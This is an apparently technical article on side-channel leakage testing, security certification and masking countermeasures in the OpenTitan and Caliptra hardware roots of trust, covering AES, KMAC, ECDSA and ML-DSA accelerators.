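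The expected value crosses 4.5 at about 405,000 traces per set. The chip is the same in every row, so a report that a design "passed TVLA" is of little use without the number of traces. Trace counts from different set-ups are not directly comparable either. Simulated traces contain very little noise, and *On Certifying PQC Implementations at “High” Assurance Level* (Saarinen, 2025) suggests that they might therefore reveal a leak with 10% of the traces that a laboratory measurement would need.

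The results also depend on the values the tester chooses. Suppose a chip leaks the number of ones in a 256-bit key. Random keys have 128 ones on average, so if the fixed key has 128, the averages match and the test misses the leak. Testers can guard against this by trying several fixed values. A chip can also fail the test because of differences that would not help an attacker. For example, an ML-DSA private key includes some public data, and the chip may fail if that data varies in the random set. Saarinen avoids this by varying only the secret parts.

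### When the test and the attack disagree

A design can fail TVLA without giving an attacker a practical way to recover the key. Suppose a chip copies a 256-bit key into an empty register in one clock cycle, and its power use reveals how many of the bits are 1. A fixed key with 140 ones differs clearly from the average of 128 for random keys, so the chip fails. But an attacker who learned the exact number of ones would gain only about 5 bits of information on average, leaving roughly 2²⁵¹ possible keys, and repeating the measurement would only give the same number. Saarinen similarly argues that Adams Bridge, which failed TVLA in a simulation, might still resist key recovery in practice because it moves so many bits at once that an attacker learns little about each one.

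Such a failure still needs investigation because an attacker may recover the same key more easily from later leakage, when the chip combines it with the known, changing inputs that CPA requires.

A masked design can also pass first-order TVLA and still leak its key to an attacker who combines two points in each trace. For example, a chip might split a secret bit s into random shares m₀ and m₁, so that s = m₀ ⊕ m₁, handle the shares at different moments, and use one extra unit of power whenever a share is 1. The average extra power at each moment is half a unit whether s is 0 or 1, so a test that compares averages finds no difference, however many traces the tester records.

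The attacker subtracts that half unit from both readings and multiplies the results. If s is 0, the shares are equal, and the product is ½ × ½ or (−½) × (−½), both of which are +¼. If s is 1, the shares differ, and the product is −¼. Each product is noisy, but averaging enough of them reveals s.

The protection therefore depends on noise. If σ is the noise's standard deviation in the same units, this attack needs about 4σ² + 2 times as many traces as an attack on an unmasked bit, which is 6 times as many when σ is 1 and 402 times when σ is 10. In Electronic Design's *Building an Efficient Side-Channel-Resilient Post-Quantum Root-of-Trust Design*, two lowRISC engineers write that higher-order leakage "typically disappears in the measurement noise". That may be true of a particular chip and measuring set-up, but masking alone does not guarantee it. A second-order version of TVLA applies the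 t-test to products like these, but it takes much more work because an operation of 139,150 cycles has nearly ten billion pairs of cycles to test.

A design that resists every published attack may still be vulnerable to others. Saarinen points out that an attack paper usually describes whichever weakness was easiest to exploit on one target and isn't meant to list the rest. Published attacks may also be scarce because researchers have had few designs to study, as was once the case for ML-DSA hardware.

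### How Common Criteria scores an attack

Common Criteria evaluators try to break the product themselves and then score what each successful attack cost. They score it once for identification, which means working out the attack for the first time, and again for exploitation, which means repeating it on another device. Saarinen gives this example, using the European guide for smartcards and similar devices:

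| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 2 (under a week) | 6 (under a month) |
| Expertise | 5 (expert) | 4 (expert) |
| Knowledge of the product | 4 (sensitive) | 0 (public) |
| Number of devices needed | 0 (under ten) | 0 (under ten) |
| Equipment | 3 (specialized) | 4 (specialized) |
| Open samples (devices the evaluator can configure freely) | 0 (public) | 0 (public) |
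| **Subtotal** | **14** | **14** |

The total is 28. A higher score means a more difficult attack, and the easiest successful attack determines the level that the product can reach:

| Lowest score of a successful attack | Level | Attack potential |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | AVA_VAN.1 | Basic |
| 16–20 | AVA_VAN.2 | Basic |
| 21–24 | AVA_VAN.3 | Enhanced-basic |
| 25–30 | AVA_VAN.4 | Moderate |
| 31 or more | AVA_VAN.5 | High |

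A product vulnerable to the example attack can reach AVA_VAN.4 but not AVA_VAN.5, the level OpenTitan is aiming for. If the "sensitive" information had been public, the attack would have scored 24 and the product could have reached only AVA_VAN.3. An open project may therefore need stronger countermeasures to make up for the points a manufacturer earns by restricting its documents.

The number of traces has no row of its own and affects the score mainly through the time needed to record them. For example, recording a million traces of Caliptra's UDS derivation at one cold boot per second would take well under a month, so it would add at most 6 points for time in the exploitation column.

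According to Saarinen, buyers of roots of trust and security chips commonly require AVA_VAN.3 or AVA_VAN.5. lowRISC has chosen two protection profiles (standard lists of requirements for a type of product) for OpenTitan, and both require AVA_VAN.5. PP-0084 covers separate security chips, and PP-0117 covers secure blocks inside larger chips. Caliptra is a block of the second kind, so embedding a root of trust in a processor does not rule out certification at the highest level.

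### What FIPS 140-3 tests

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, and federal agencies require it for many purchases. Laboratories compare a module's outputs with known answers to check that it computes its algorithms correctly. They also check its design and documents against a list of requirements, which Saarinen describes as "checklist compliance". The standard has a category for non-invasive attacks, which include power analysis, but Saarinen said in 2025 that leakage testing for the higher security levels was being introduced only slowly.

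A FIPS certificate may provide little information about side channels, as two certificates for products built on Google's Titan chips show. *Certificate #5166* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers a Titan microcontroller that checks a machine's boot code. The microcontroller is certified at level 1, the lowest of four, and its entry for non-invasive security is "N/A". NIST's *Certificate #5087* covers a login token based on a Titan chip. The token reached level 3 for physical security, but its entry for non-invasive security is also "N/A". The certificates therefore give a buyer no assurance that the chips are free of side-channel leaks, though they aren't evidence of leaks either.

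### Which certificates the two projects hold

No certificate for Caliptra or OpenTitan silicon had been found by early December 2026. lowRISC's *OpenTitan* describes a design intended to meet FIPS and Common Criteria requirements but does not name a certificate. Google did not mention one in its March 2026 announcement either. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes tests at a site certified for Common Criteria work, but the site's certification does not cover the chip.

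Neither project appears by name among the FIPS modules awaiting approval. NIST's *Modules In Process List* had 181 entries under review on 30 November 2026, nine of them hidden, and its *IUT List* had 226 in laboratory testing two days earlier, one of them hidden. The projects' absence is weak evidence that neither has been submitted for validation, because listing is voluntary on the first list and both lists omit modules already certified. A chip containing Caliptra would also probably be listed under its manufacturer's product name. Micron, for example, has two drive-controller "security subsystems" in testing, and it is not clear from their names whose design they use.

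Nuvoton, which manufactures OpenTitan's first chip, has a recent certificate for another security chip. sec-certs' *NPCT7xx TPM2.0 rev 1.59, configuration version 1.1.5.5* (2026) records a French certificate at AVA_VAN.4, valid from April 2026. A certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration. Zorz (2026) explains in *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* that it does not establish that the product is secure today.

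A certificate for one company's processor would not cover another company's, even if both used identical Caliptra RTL. Each integrator would have to pay for its own evaluation, and a buyer would have to check that the certificate covers side-channel testing of the finished chip.

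## Countermeasures in OpenTitan

Without a certificate to go by, outsiders have to judge OpenTitan's hardening from its design and published tests. The main defence is first-order masking. The AES and KMAC blocks implement it in hardware, while OTBN, the coprocessor for public-key cryptography, relies largely on its software for masking. According to lowRISC's *Security IP*, Caliptra also uses many of OpenTitan's security blocks.

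### AES and domain-oriented masking

AES encrypts a 16-byte block in ten or more rounds. Most steps of a round only move or XOR bits, so the chip can perform them on each share separately. The exception is the S-box, which replaces each byte with another by a fixed rule and needs many ANDs in its circuit. OpenTitan protects these ANDs with domain-oriented masking (DOM), which Gross, Mangard and Korak (2016) described in *An Efficient Side-Channel Protected AES Implementation with Arbitrary Protection Order*.

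DOM assigns each share to a "domain" and controls every point at which values from different domains meet. For two secret bits a and b, it uses the masked AND described earlier and adds a register, written here as Reg:

c₀ = a₀b₀ ⊕ Reg(a₀b₁ ⊕ r)

c₁ = a₁b₁ ⊕ Reg(a₁b₀ ⊕ r)

The products a₀b₀ and a₁b₁ each stay within one domain. The other two, a₀b₁ and a₁b₀, mix domains, so the circuit adds the random bit r to each before adding the result to a domain's share.

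The register stops glitches, the brief wrong values that appear when signals reach a gate at different times. If the wire carrying r is slow and still holds 0, then without the register, the last XOR in the first line would briefly compute a₀b₀ ⊕ a₀b₁, which depends on the unmasked b. The register takes a new value only on a clock tick, after a₀b₁ ⊕ r has settled, so the last XOR never receives a₀b₁ without its mask. This adds one clock cycle of delay.

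This AND is safe only if a and b were split into shares independently. If a circuit used it to multiply a by itself, one product would be a₀a₁, which is 1 half the time when a is 0 and never when a is 1. The AES S-box multiplies related values, so OpenTitan's circuit masks one of them with another random value p, using the identity ab = a(b ⊕ p) ⊕ ap. Teros Technology's *Entity*, a page generated from a version of the source code, lists 28 random bits in total for each use of the S-box.

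According to OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* for AES, the masked S-box takes five clock cycles instead of one, which raises the time for a block of AES-128 from 12 cycles to 56. The whole masked unit occupies the area of about 136,000 simple logic gates (gate equivalents). An unmasked unit with fewer features that supports only AES-128 would need 12,000 to 22,000.

OpenTitan also offers a smaller masked S-box that finishes in one cycle, but discourages its use because it may be vulnerable to a published attack that looks for collisions between S-boxes. Masked circuits can therefore differ considerably in which attacks they resist. A code change recorded in Open Se Cura's *[aes] Improve DOM S-Box* refined the DOM S-box by adding registers so that each stage receives new data only in the cycle in which it has work to do. Earlier switching would use power on half-finished values.

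The masks come from a pseudo-random number generator inside the AES unit. An attacker who could predict its output could defeat the masking. The unit can reseed the generator from the chip's entropy source whenever it receives a new key, and it also reseeds after a number of blocks that software can set.

Two further measures reduce leakage that masking does not remove. The unit runs 20 S-boxes at once, 16 for the data and four for the round keys, so when an attacker tries to combine two points of leakage from one S-box, the others add noise. During the last round, the unit overwrites its internal state with pseudo-random data. Otherwise, one round's result would replace another's in the same register, leaking the number of bits that changed.

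In GCM mode, AES also produces a tag that lets the recipient detect tampering. An attacker who recovered either of two secret values used to compute the tag could forge tags, though not decrypt messages. OpenTitan masks both values and gives each share of the more sensitive one its own multiplier. A multiplication then takes 32 cycles instead of 8, but runs alongside the encryption and does not slow it down.

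Data enters and leaves the AES unit unmasked. This does little harm to an ordinary message, but if a chip used the output of one AES operation as the key for the next, that key would be unmasked between the two operations. OpenTitan therefore warns against deriving a chain of keys with AES and uses KMAC instead.

### The masked Keccak core

OpenTitan's key manager derives all its keys with KMAC, which is built on Keccak, the function behind the SHA-3 hashes. Keccak scrambles 1,600 bits in 24 rounds. OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* for KMAC describes a core that stores these bits in two shares, 3,200 bits in all. The early steps of each round only XOR bits and move them around, so the circuit has a separate copy of these steps for each share.

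The Chi step is harder to mask because it computes each new bit from three old ones as x ⊕ (¬y AND z), where ¬ swaps 0 and 1. Each round therefore needs 1,600 ANDs. To save area, the design has 800 DOM circuits and uses each one twice per round. A round takes four cycles, so all 24 rounds take 96 cycles. The masked round logic is more than twice as large as the unmasked version.

The 800 circuits need 800 fresh random bits. If these are not available, the core waits rather than reusing old ones, which puts secrecy ahead of availability. OpenTitan warns that the wait can lock up the whole chip if software has switched off the entropy source to save power.

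The key manager always delivers its key to the KMAC core in two shares. Messages from software arrive unmasked, and the core can split them into shares as it loads them. Software cannot read the core's internal state while the core derives a key for the key manager. OpenTitan's *KMAC HWIP Technical Specification* claims only first-order protection for this design.

### What OTBN leaves to its software

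OTBN runs programs for RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Its hardware cannot distinguish secret numbers in a program from public ones, so the programmer has to split the secrets into shares and keep the shares apart. A secret leaks if the program writes both shares to the same register or reads one right after the other over the same wires. To prevent the leak from consecutive reads, an example in OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* for OTBN puts a dummy instruction between them.

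The hardware makes such accidents less likely through a technique OpenTitan calls blanking. OTBN decodes each instruction early and forces the inputs of unused arithmetic circuits to zero. Without blanking, the operands of every instruction would reach the adder, the multiplier and the other arithmetic circuits, and all of them would switch even though the instruction uses only one.

OTBN also wipes its registers after every reset and at the end of every program. It first overwrites them with pseudo-random numbers and requests a new seed, then overwrites them again with numbers generated from that seed. If it cannot get the seed, it locks itself until the next reset. Unlike the registers, its memories hold data only in scrambled form, so a wipe can make their contents unreadable by replacing the scrambling key.

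Elliptic-curve signatures show how much remains for the program. Each ECDSA signature uses the private key d and a fresh secret number k. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can calculate d, so the program must withstand an attacker who gets a lot of information from one trace as well as one who averages over many. The most exposed step computes kG, which means adding a fixed point G on the curve to itself k times. OpenTitan lists several measures in its cryptography library for this step:

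- The program splits k into two shares that add up to k, and works through the bits of both without ever joining them.
- It also adds a random multiple of n, the number for which nG is zero. If n were 13 and k were 5, for example, it could use 5 + 3 × 13 = 44, because 44G and 5G are the same point. The bits it processes therefore change from one run to the next.
- It performs the same sequence of operations whether a bit is 0 or 1.
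- It stores each point as three numbers, and many different triples stand for the same point. At every step it switches at random to a new triple for the points it adds.

The random multiplier of n has 64 or 65 bits for the curve P-256 and 194 bits for P-384. It is longer for P-384 because that curve's n begins with 194 consecutive ones in binary. This makes n very close to a power of two, so adding a small multiple of it leaves many of k's bits almost unchanged. The longest run of ones in the n of P-256 is 65 bits.

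The final step of the signature, which combines k with the private key, also works on masked values. For RSA, the library masks the secret exponent and randomizes the base.

### The cryptography library

Keys also need protection when OpenTitan's main processor copies them between blocks. The library's copy function therefore copies a key's 32-bit words in random order. A 256-bit share has eight such words. Other functions also process words in random order when they compare or XOR two values.

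The library also fills a buffer with random data before writing a secret to it. If the buffer held zeros, the number of bits that changed would equal the number of ones in the secret.

HMAC gets less protection than KMAC. The only side-channel measure OpenTitan lists specifically for HMAC is shuffling while it hashes the key. The library also covers gaps in the hardware's defences against faults. The AES unit has no countermeasure for errors an attacker causes in the data it is processing, so the library decrypts each result and checks that it matches the original. It likewise verifies each ECDSA signature after making it.

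### Masked ML-DSA

OTBN in the chip now on sale cannot run ML-DSA. It has 8 KiB of memory for instructions and 4 KiB for data. lowRISC found that a protected signing program needed 164 KiB for data, which its engineers later reduced to less than 32 KiB. OTBN is also built for numbers 256 bits wide, while ML-DSA works on long lists of numbers that fit in 24 bits, so most of each register would go unused. It has no direct connection to the KMAC block, which could do the heavy hashing ML-DSA requires. The chip's main processor can run ML-DSA, but lowRISC recommends OTBN wherever side channels matter.

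Masking ML-DSA requires converting between two kinds of shares, a difficulty that is much smaller in older algorithms. The hashing steps consist of XORs and ANDs, which suit Boolean shares (values that XOR to the secret). The polynomial arithmetic consists of additions and multiplications modulo a prime, which suit arithmetic shares (values that add up to the secret). The shares have to be converted whenever the algorithm switches between the two kinds of operation.

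If the secret is 11 and the modulus is 13, then 7 and 4 are arithmetic shares of the secret because 7 + 4 = 11. They do not work as Boolean shares, because 0111 ⊕ 0100 = 0011, which is 3. The chip cannot convert them by adding them and splitting the sum into Boolean shares, because the secret would then appear on a wire.

To convert arithmetic shares to Boolean shares safely, the chip first splits each arithmetic share into two Boolean shares, for example 7 = 0010 ⊕ 0101 and 4 = 1001 ⊕ 1101. A masked adder then adds the two numbers bit by bit, using masked ANDs for the carries, and outputs the sum modulo 13, here 11, as two Boolean shares. To convert Boolean shares to arithmetic shares, the chip picks a random number and uses the masked adder to subtract it from the secret. The random number and the difference are the new arithmetic shares.

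This is slow in software because each addition needs a long series of masked ANDs. Working with ETH Zürich, lowRISC measured signing with ML-DSA-65, the middle of three sizes. Masking raised the time from 4.5 million clock cycles to 107 million, a factor of about 24. Conversions and masked additions accounted for 89% of the added time. That version of OTBN lacked some extensions that speed up the unmasked part of the work. lowRISC estimates that with these extensions, signing with masking in software would be about a hundred times slower than without masking.

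The OpenTitan project therefore decided to put the masked adder and both conversions into hardware, along with other extensions:

| Extension to OTBN | Added area (gate equivalents) | Increase over the first-generation OTBN |
|---|---|---|
| Data memory, from 4 to 32 KiB | 440,000 | 72% |
| Masking accelerator | 57,000 | 9% |
| Instruction memory, from 8 to 16 KiB | 50,000 | 8% |
| Connection to KMAC | 35,000 | 6% |
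| Instructions that process eight 32-bit numbers at once | 23,000 | 4% |

Together they roughly double the size of OTBN, and memory accounts for about 80% of the increase. The masking accelerator combines two-share masking with shuffling. It converts eight numbers in 22 or 23 cycles, or slightly more when it has to redraw a random number. lowRISC puts the remaining overhead of masking at less than 30% for ML-DSA-87, the largest size, compared with an unprotected version that has the new instructions and the connection to KMAC.

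ML-DSA discards some attempts at a signature and starts again. In a later article, lowRISC reports that each attempt takes about 800,000 cycles. ML-DSA-87 needs 3.85 attempts on average, so a signature takes around 3.1 million cycles, or 15 milliseconds at 200 MHz.

None of this is in silicon yet. The extensions are intended for the second generation of OpenTitan. The masked signing program is public, and lowRISC has formally verified the accelerator, but the program builds many other masked operations on top of it in software. Nobody has yet measured the complete program on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can rewire to behave like a new design, though lowRISC and ETH Zürich did measure the earlier, slower version on one. The new program also has no protection against fault injection. lowRISC predicts that it "withstands future evaluations both formal and practical".

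### How engineers check the masking before manufacture

A leak found after manufacture may require a new chip, so OpenTitan's engineers look for leaks in three ways before they send a design to the factory:

| Method | What it examines | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal verification with CocoAlma | The arrangement of gates, including the effects of glitches | Any place where shares of a secret combine, with the gate and the clock cycle | Weak random numbers, and changes that later design tools make to the gates |
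| Simulation with PROLEAD | Values inside the circuit for fixed and random data | Values that depend statistically on the secret | Effects too small for the number of simulated runs, and physical effects outside the simulation |
| Measurement on an FPGA | The power use of a complete design running real software | Leaks that arise when blocks and software interact | Leaks specific to the wiring of the final chip |

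By default, CocoAlma checks gates produced by Yosys, an open-source design tool, but a manufacturer may use a commercial tool that arranges them differently. lowRISC says OpenTitan's partners have developed a way to check the AES S-box gates that the manufacturer's process produces.

Unlike CocoAlma, PROLEAD can include the random number generator, but it did not expose the weakness that outside researchers noticed in OpenTitan's original AES generator. The replacement generator is based on Trivium, a published cipher, and lowRISC repeated the tests with it.

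Measurements on an FPGA come closest to a real attack, but they are slow and hard to interpret. A trace records the activity of the whole device, so a tester who sees a leak may not know which line of RTL causes it. lowRISC has found that small variations in how the same design is loaded onto the FPGA can change the results, making it hard to tell whether a fix has worked. The engineers therefore use the two software tools during development and take measurements before they close the design and again before manufacture.

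Outsiders can repeat these measurements with a public set-up called ot-sca. According to OpenTitan's *Getting Started*, it uses two commercial boards, one with an FPGA large enough for the full Earl Grey design and one that records the FPGA's power use. OpenTitan's *Penetration Testing Framework* runs on both the FPGA and manufactured chips, so a tester can compare the two. Fraunhofer AISEC has since tested manufactured chips in its laboratory.

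### The price of a second-order AES

All of OpenTitan's masking uses two shares, so only noise and, in places, shuffling hinder an attacker who combines two points of leakage. A third share would force the attacker to combine three points. In the simple model used earlier for a single secret bit, with noise of σ = 10, two shares multiply the number of traces needed by 402, and three shares multiply it by about 161,000. On a quiet chip, with σ = 1, the factors are 6 and 31.

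With three shares, each AND needs nine products and three random bits, compared with four products and one random bit for two shares. *Smooth Passage with the Guards* (Gigerl, Klug and colleagues, 2024) works out the overhead of second-order masking for a complete AES based on OpenTitan's architecture. It argues that first-order protection often falls short in practice.

Gigerl and colleagues could not simply add a share to the existing S-box because one of the multipliers in the original DOM design leaks to a second-order attacker, as other researchers had shown in 2019. Repairing the multiplier would have increased the random bits needed per S-box from 84 to 104, so the team rearranged the circuit and reduced the number to 78. With 20 S-boxes and ten rounds, each encryption would still need 15,600 random bits. The team reduced this to 3,200 by using shares of other, unrelated bytes in the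 cipher as masks. A generator that produces 64 bits per clock cycle can supply them.

The resulting design takes five cycles per round and 51 per block, about as fast as OpenTitan's. Including its generator, it occupies 116,600 gate equivalents, compared with 142,100 for a version that uses only fresh random bits. These area figures are not directly comparable with those for OpenTitan's AES unit, which has more functions and was synthesized for a different manufacturing process.

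The design is also much harder to prove secure. Verifying one S-box took about a day and a half on an 88-core machine. An attempt to verify a whole round had run for 55 days without finding a leak or finishing. Gigerl and colleagues instead verified parts of a round separately and make no formal claim beyond one round.

Gigerl and colleagues measured the full encryption on an FPGA. The t-test found no first-order or second-order leakage in 100 million traces. Third-order leakage appeared, as expected with three shares. When they switched off the random numbers, 100,000 traces were enough to reveal a leak, which confirms that the equipment could detect one. The International Association for Cryptologic Research, which published the paper, gave the code its "Results Reproduced" badge.

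OpenTitan's documentation still describes an AES unit with two shares, so its resistance to a second-order attack depends on how noisy the finished chip is.

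## Countermeasures in Caliptra

Caliptra's designers count on the rest of the chip to hide some of its signal. CHIPS Alliance expects the block to take up less than one square millimetre of a much larger chip. It concludes that Caliptra needs side-channel protection only against "extremely resourceful attackers" who can separate its power use from everything else. But that noise may be weaker early in boot, when Caliptra handles its most valuable keys. Protection inside the block also varies widely from one circuit to another:

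| Circuit | What it handles | Side-channel countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| P-384 signature engine | ECDSA private keys | Scalar blinding, randomized point coordinates, masked final step |
| HMAC | The UDS, the CDIs and keys derived from them | First-order masking |
| UDS-decryption engine | The obfuscation key and the UDS | None named |
| AES, from OpenTitan | Keys for drives and other data | First-order masking |
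| SHA-2 | Messages and measurements | None |
| SHA-3, from OpenTitan | Mostly public messages | None required |
| Adams Bridge | ML-DSA and ML-KEM private keys | Masking for part of the arithmetic, shuffling for the rest |

### The P-384 signature engine

Caliptra makes its ECDSA signatures on the curve P-384. The engine derives a secret number k from the private key d and the message hash h. It then computes the point kG, takes the public number r from the result, and calculates the other half of the signature:

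s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) mod n

Here n is the number for which nG is zero. The engine derives k instead of drawing it at random, so signing the same message twice uses the same k. An attacker could then average many traces of the same calculation unless something else changes between runs.

Caliptra's signing engine uses scalar blinding to randomize k, the secret number generated for each signature. Like OpenTitan's software, it adds a random multiple of n, the curve's order, to k. The random multiplier has 192 bits, so the blinded number has 576 bits instead of 384 and the multiplication takes 50% longer. The multiplier is two bits shorter than OpenTitan's for this curve, so it only partly hides the top two bits of k. An attacker would need partial information about those bits from a very large number of signatures to learn anything about the private key, d. CHIPS Alliance lets chipmakers change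 the multiplier's length.

The engine also represents the starting point G by a randomly chosen triple of numbers, which adds no time or area. Caliptra chooses a triple only at the start, whereas OpenTitan chooses new ones at every step. Both perform the same sequence of operations whether a bit of the scalar is 0 or 1.

The product r·d needs its own protection because r is public and changes with each signature while d stays the same, which are the conditions CPA requires. CHIPS Alliance found that an attacker could exploit this step with few traces if it were unprotected, so the engine masks d before the multiplication. Masking adds little to the total time because the step is short.

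These measures depend on firmware supplying a different random input for every operation, as CHIPS Alliance requires. The engine expands that input into all the random numbers it needs. An internal counter also changes these numbers, which gives some protection if firmware repeats an input.

CHIPS Alliance tested the engine with TVLA but raised the threshold from 4.5 to 7. A trace of one operation has about 5 million samples, so noise alone would push about 33 of them past 4.5. The higher threshold removes almost all of these false alarms but requires about 2.4 times as many traces to detect the same leak. CHIPS Alliance reports no leakage that depends on the private key after 20,000 traces. If those traces were split evenly between the two sets TVLA compares, the test would probably miss a difference smaller than 10% of the noise's standard deviation.

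A second test, with 64,000 traces and varying messages, did produce values beyond the threshold. The largest in absolute value, −40, came from a step that processes the public message hash. Six others, between 7.3 and 9.1 in absolute value, came from a step labelled "inv_q", apparently the calculation of k⁻¹. CHIPS Alliance calls these samples sparse and concludes that the engine does not leak. However, k is secret and changes with the message, and noise would almost never produce an absolute value above 7, even in 5 million samples. The inv_q values still don't prove that an attacker could recover k.

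### HMAC and the decryption of the UDS

The HMAC circuit derives the first CDI from the UDS, and it also derives most of the later secrets in the chain. It uses first-order masking, which makes it about 10% slower and adds little area. Each run of the SHA-512 hash inside it needs 6,432 random bits, and one HMAC takes at least four runs, so it needs at least 25,728 bits. The circuit generates these bits from a 384-bit seed with a linear-feedback shift register, which makes each new bit by XORing earlier ones.

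Such a generator is small, and CHIPS Alliance cites research that found this kind of randomness sufficient for masking. But its bits are related in simple ways, and anyone who learned its internal state could predict the masks. Because OpenTitan's original AES generator had a problem, Caliptra's deserves testing together with the circuit it protects. CHIPS Alliance reports such a test only for the P-384 engine, which contains its own masked HMAC and showed no leakage during key generation in 200,000 traces. CHIPS Alliance gives no measurements for the separate HMAC circuit that processes the UDS.

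The clearest gap in Caliptra's countermeasures is in the circuit that decrypts the UDS. It uses an AES core from Secworks, an open-source hardware project, and CHIPS Alliance's hardware specification names no side-channel countermeasure for it. But the main Caliptra specification lists side-channel protection as the safeguard for both the UDS and the obfuscation key, and recommends "decoy value generation" against power analysis. Caliptra 2.x also contains OpenTitan's masked AES unit but doesn't use it to decrypt the UDS.

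The danger is limited because this circuit runs only at cold boot and always decrypts the same seed on a given chip. An attacker using ordinary CPA would need many chips that share an obfuscation key and would have to know the encrypted values in their fuses.

The key vault also stores keys unmasked. Each slot holds 512 bits, and a Caliptra HMAC key fills it, leaving no room for a second share. The hardware copies a key from the vault into a cryptographic circuit as 32-bit words, so even a masked circuit receives its key unmasked, whereas OpenTitan's KMAC core receives a masked key.

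CHIPS Alliance leaves the SHA-2 circuits unprotected, arguing that a hash function has no secret key and that hashing the same message repeatedly gives an attacker the same signal each time. This is reasonable as long as firmware never uses these circuits to hash a secret.

### Blocks taken from OpenTitan

Caliptra's SHA-3 block comes from OpenTitan's KMAC design, but CHIPS Alliance does not require it to resist side-channel attacks. CHIPS Alliance says the messages the block hashes are either not secret or belong to a drive-encryption protocol in which hardening "would not be meaningful". A buyer therefore cannot assume that a reused block has the same protection in both projects.

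The AES unit keeps the masking that OpenTitan's engineers checked with CocoAlma and PROLEAD. According to CHIPS Alliance, engineers also used CocoAlma to check GHASH, the part of the unit that computes the tag in GCM mode, at every step from loading the secrets to producing the tag. They made small changes to fix the problems it found, such as adding a one-cycle pause that lets signals settle before the circuit removes a mask. The changes added only about 160 gate equivalents, and the final design passed the check, which took 66 minutes.

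The engineers then measured the design on an FPGA. They found no leakage in 10 million traces of GHASH processing associated data, which is authenticated but not encrypted. Other steps, tested with a million traces, showed leakage, much of it from values that need not be secret. The important leakage occurred when the AES core passed a secret GHASH key, split into two shares, to GHASH. CHIPS Alliance attributes this to the FPGA, whose design tool may have placed registers for both shares in the same logic cell.

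To check this explanation, the engineers repeated the test with the same key in both sets of traces, and the leak disappeared. But any leak of the GHASH key would have disappeared, whatever its cause, because that key was now identical in both sets. CocoAlma provides better evidence for the explanation, since the tool found no place in the gates where the shares combine. Measurements on a manufactured chip could show whether the explanation is correct.

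### Where ML-DSA exposes its secret

Adams Bridge supports only the largest version of ML-DSA, ML-DSA-87. The main secret, s1, consists of seven polynomials, each with 256 coefficients between −2 and 2. In simplified form, signing works like this:

1. The signer generates a random secret y, also seven polynomials, with coefficients as large as 524,288.
2. It multiplies y by a public matrix and rounds the result.
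3. It hashes the rounded result together with the message to get the challenge c, a polynomial with 60 coefficients equal to 1 or −1 and 196 equal to 0.
4. It computes z = y + c·s1.
5. It checks that z and some related values are small enough. If they aren't, it discards the attempt and starts again with a new y.

The signature contains z and enough information for anyone to compute c. Outsiders cannot work out s1 from z and c because they do not know y.

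The chip computes c·s1 before adding y, and side-channel leakage from that multiplication can expose s1. The attacker learns a new c from every signature while s1 stays the same, as with r and the fixed secret d in ECDSA's r·d. The chip must also protect y, because an attacker who learned it for one signature could subtract it from z and usually solve for s1.

The usual way of multiplying two such polynomials takes 65,536 multiplications. The NTT makes this faster by turning each polynomial into a list of 256 new numbers. The chip then multiplies the two lists position by position, a step called point-wise multiplication, which takes 256 multiplications. The INTT turns the result back into a polynomial in eight stages of 128 "butterflies", small calculations that each combine two numbers into two new ones.

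This shortcut also helps the attacker, because each product in the point-wise multiplication depends on only one secret 23-bit number. That number has about 8.4 million possible values, few enough to try them all. *Efficient CPA Attack on Hardware Implementation of ML-DSA* (Merve Karabulut and Azarderakhsh, 2025) describes an attack on an early version of Adams Bridge that targets the reduction after this multiplication.

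### What Adams Bridge masks and what it only shuffles

In the presentation *Adam's Bridge Side-Channel Protection*, Bisheh-Niasar and Emre Karabulut, two of the accelerator's designers at Microsoft, say that the circuit masks point-wise multiplication and the first stage of the INTT. From the second stage on, it uses only shuffling. Merve Karabulut, who attacked the design, is a different person.

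Masking these steps is simpler than masking an AND because c is public. Suppose the modulus is 13, the secret is 11 and the challenge value is 5. The circuit can split 11 into 7 and 4 and multiply each share by 5. This gives 35 and 20, or 9 and 7 modulo 13. The new shares add up to 16, which is 3 modulo 13, the same result as 5 × 11 modulo 13. Each butterfly in the INTT adds, subtracts and multiplies by public constants, so it can also process the shares separately.

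The difficult part is reduction, which brings a large product back below the modulus q. For ML-DSA, q is 2²³ − 2¹³ + 1, so an unmasked circuit can reduce the product by splitting it into groups of bits and recombining them. This does not work directly on arithmetic shares, because the bits of their sum depend on carries between the shares. Version 2.0 therefore converted the shares to Boolean form for the reduction and then converted them back.

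Version 2.1 replaced this with Barrett reduction, which removes multiples of q by multiplying, shifting and subtracting. For example, to reduce 6,000,000 by ML-KEM's smaller modulus, 3,329, the circuit multiplies it by the stored constant 5,039 and drops the last 24 bits of the product, which gives 1,802. It then subtracts 1,802 × 3,329 from 6,000,000 to get the remainder, 1,142. In some cases it must subtract 3,329 once more. This method saves area and time because it needs no conversion between types of share.

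Some descriptions call the masking Boolean and others arithmetic because version 2.0 used both kinds of share when reducing masked numbers, while version 2.1 uses arithmetic shares throughout these steps. The designers still describe only one masked INTT stage. CHIPS Alliance's *Adam's Bridge ML-KEM Hardware Specification* describes an engine with two sets of butterfly circuits, which normally process two stages in one pass, and masking support in the first set.

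The shuffling is also limited. The accelerator stores four coefficients at each memory address, so a polynomial occupies 64 addresses. An outside analysis, *Partial Number Theoretic Transform Masking in Post Quantum Cryptography Hardware*, reports that the circuit picks a random starting point, which allows 64 orders per stage. A fully random shuffle would allow about 2²⁹⁶. By the earlier reasoning about shuffling, an attacker facing 64 orders could need 4,096 times as many traces, or only about 64 times as many if the attacker adds up the power over all the positions.

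Bisheh-Niasar and Karabulut do not list masking for the Keccak hash core or for the sampler that produces y. Firmware can reduce the exposure of y by supplying fresh random data for each signature. CHIPS Alliance's *Adam's Bridge Hardware Specification* also allows a deterministic mode. In that mode, signing the same message again repeats y, so an attacker can average the traces. In either mode, firmware must clear the accelerator's registers and memory after each operation so that old secrets do not affect the next operation's power use.

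### The designers' security argument

The case for ending the masking after the first INTT stage is that the INTT mixes the secret numbers. Each product in point-wise multiplication depends on one secret number, each output of the first INTT stage depends on two, and each output of the second depends on four. An attacker who targets a later stage must therefore guess several secret numbers together.

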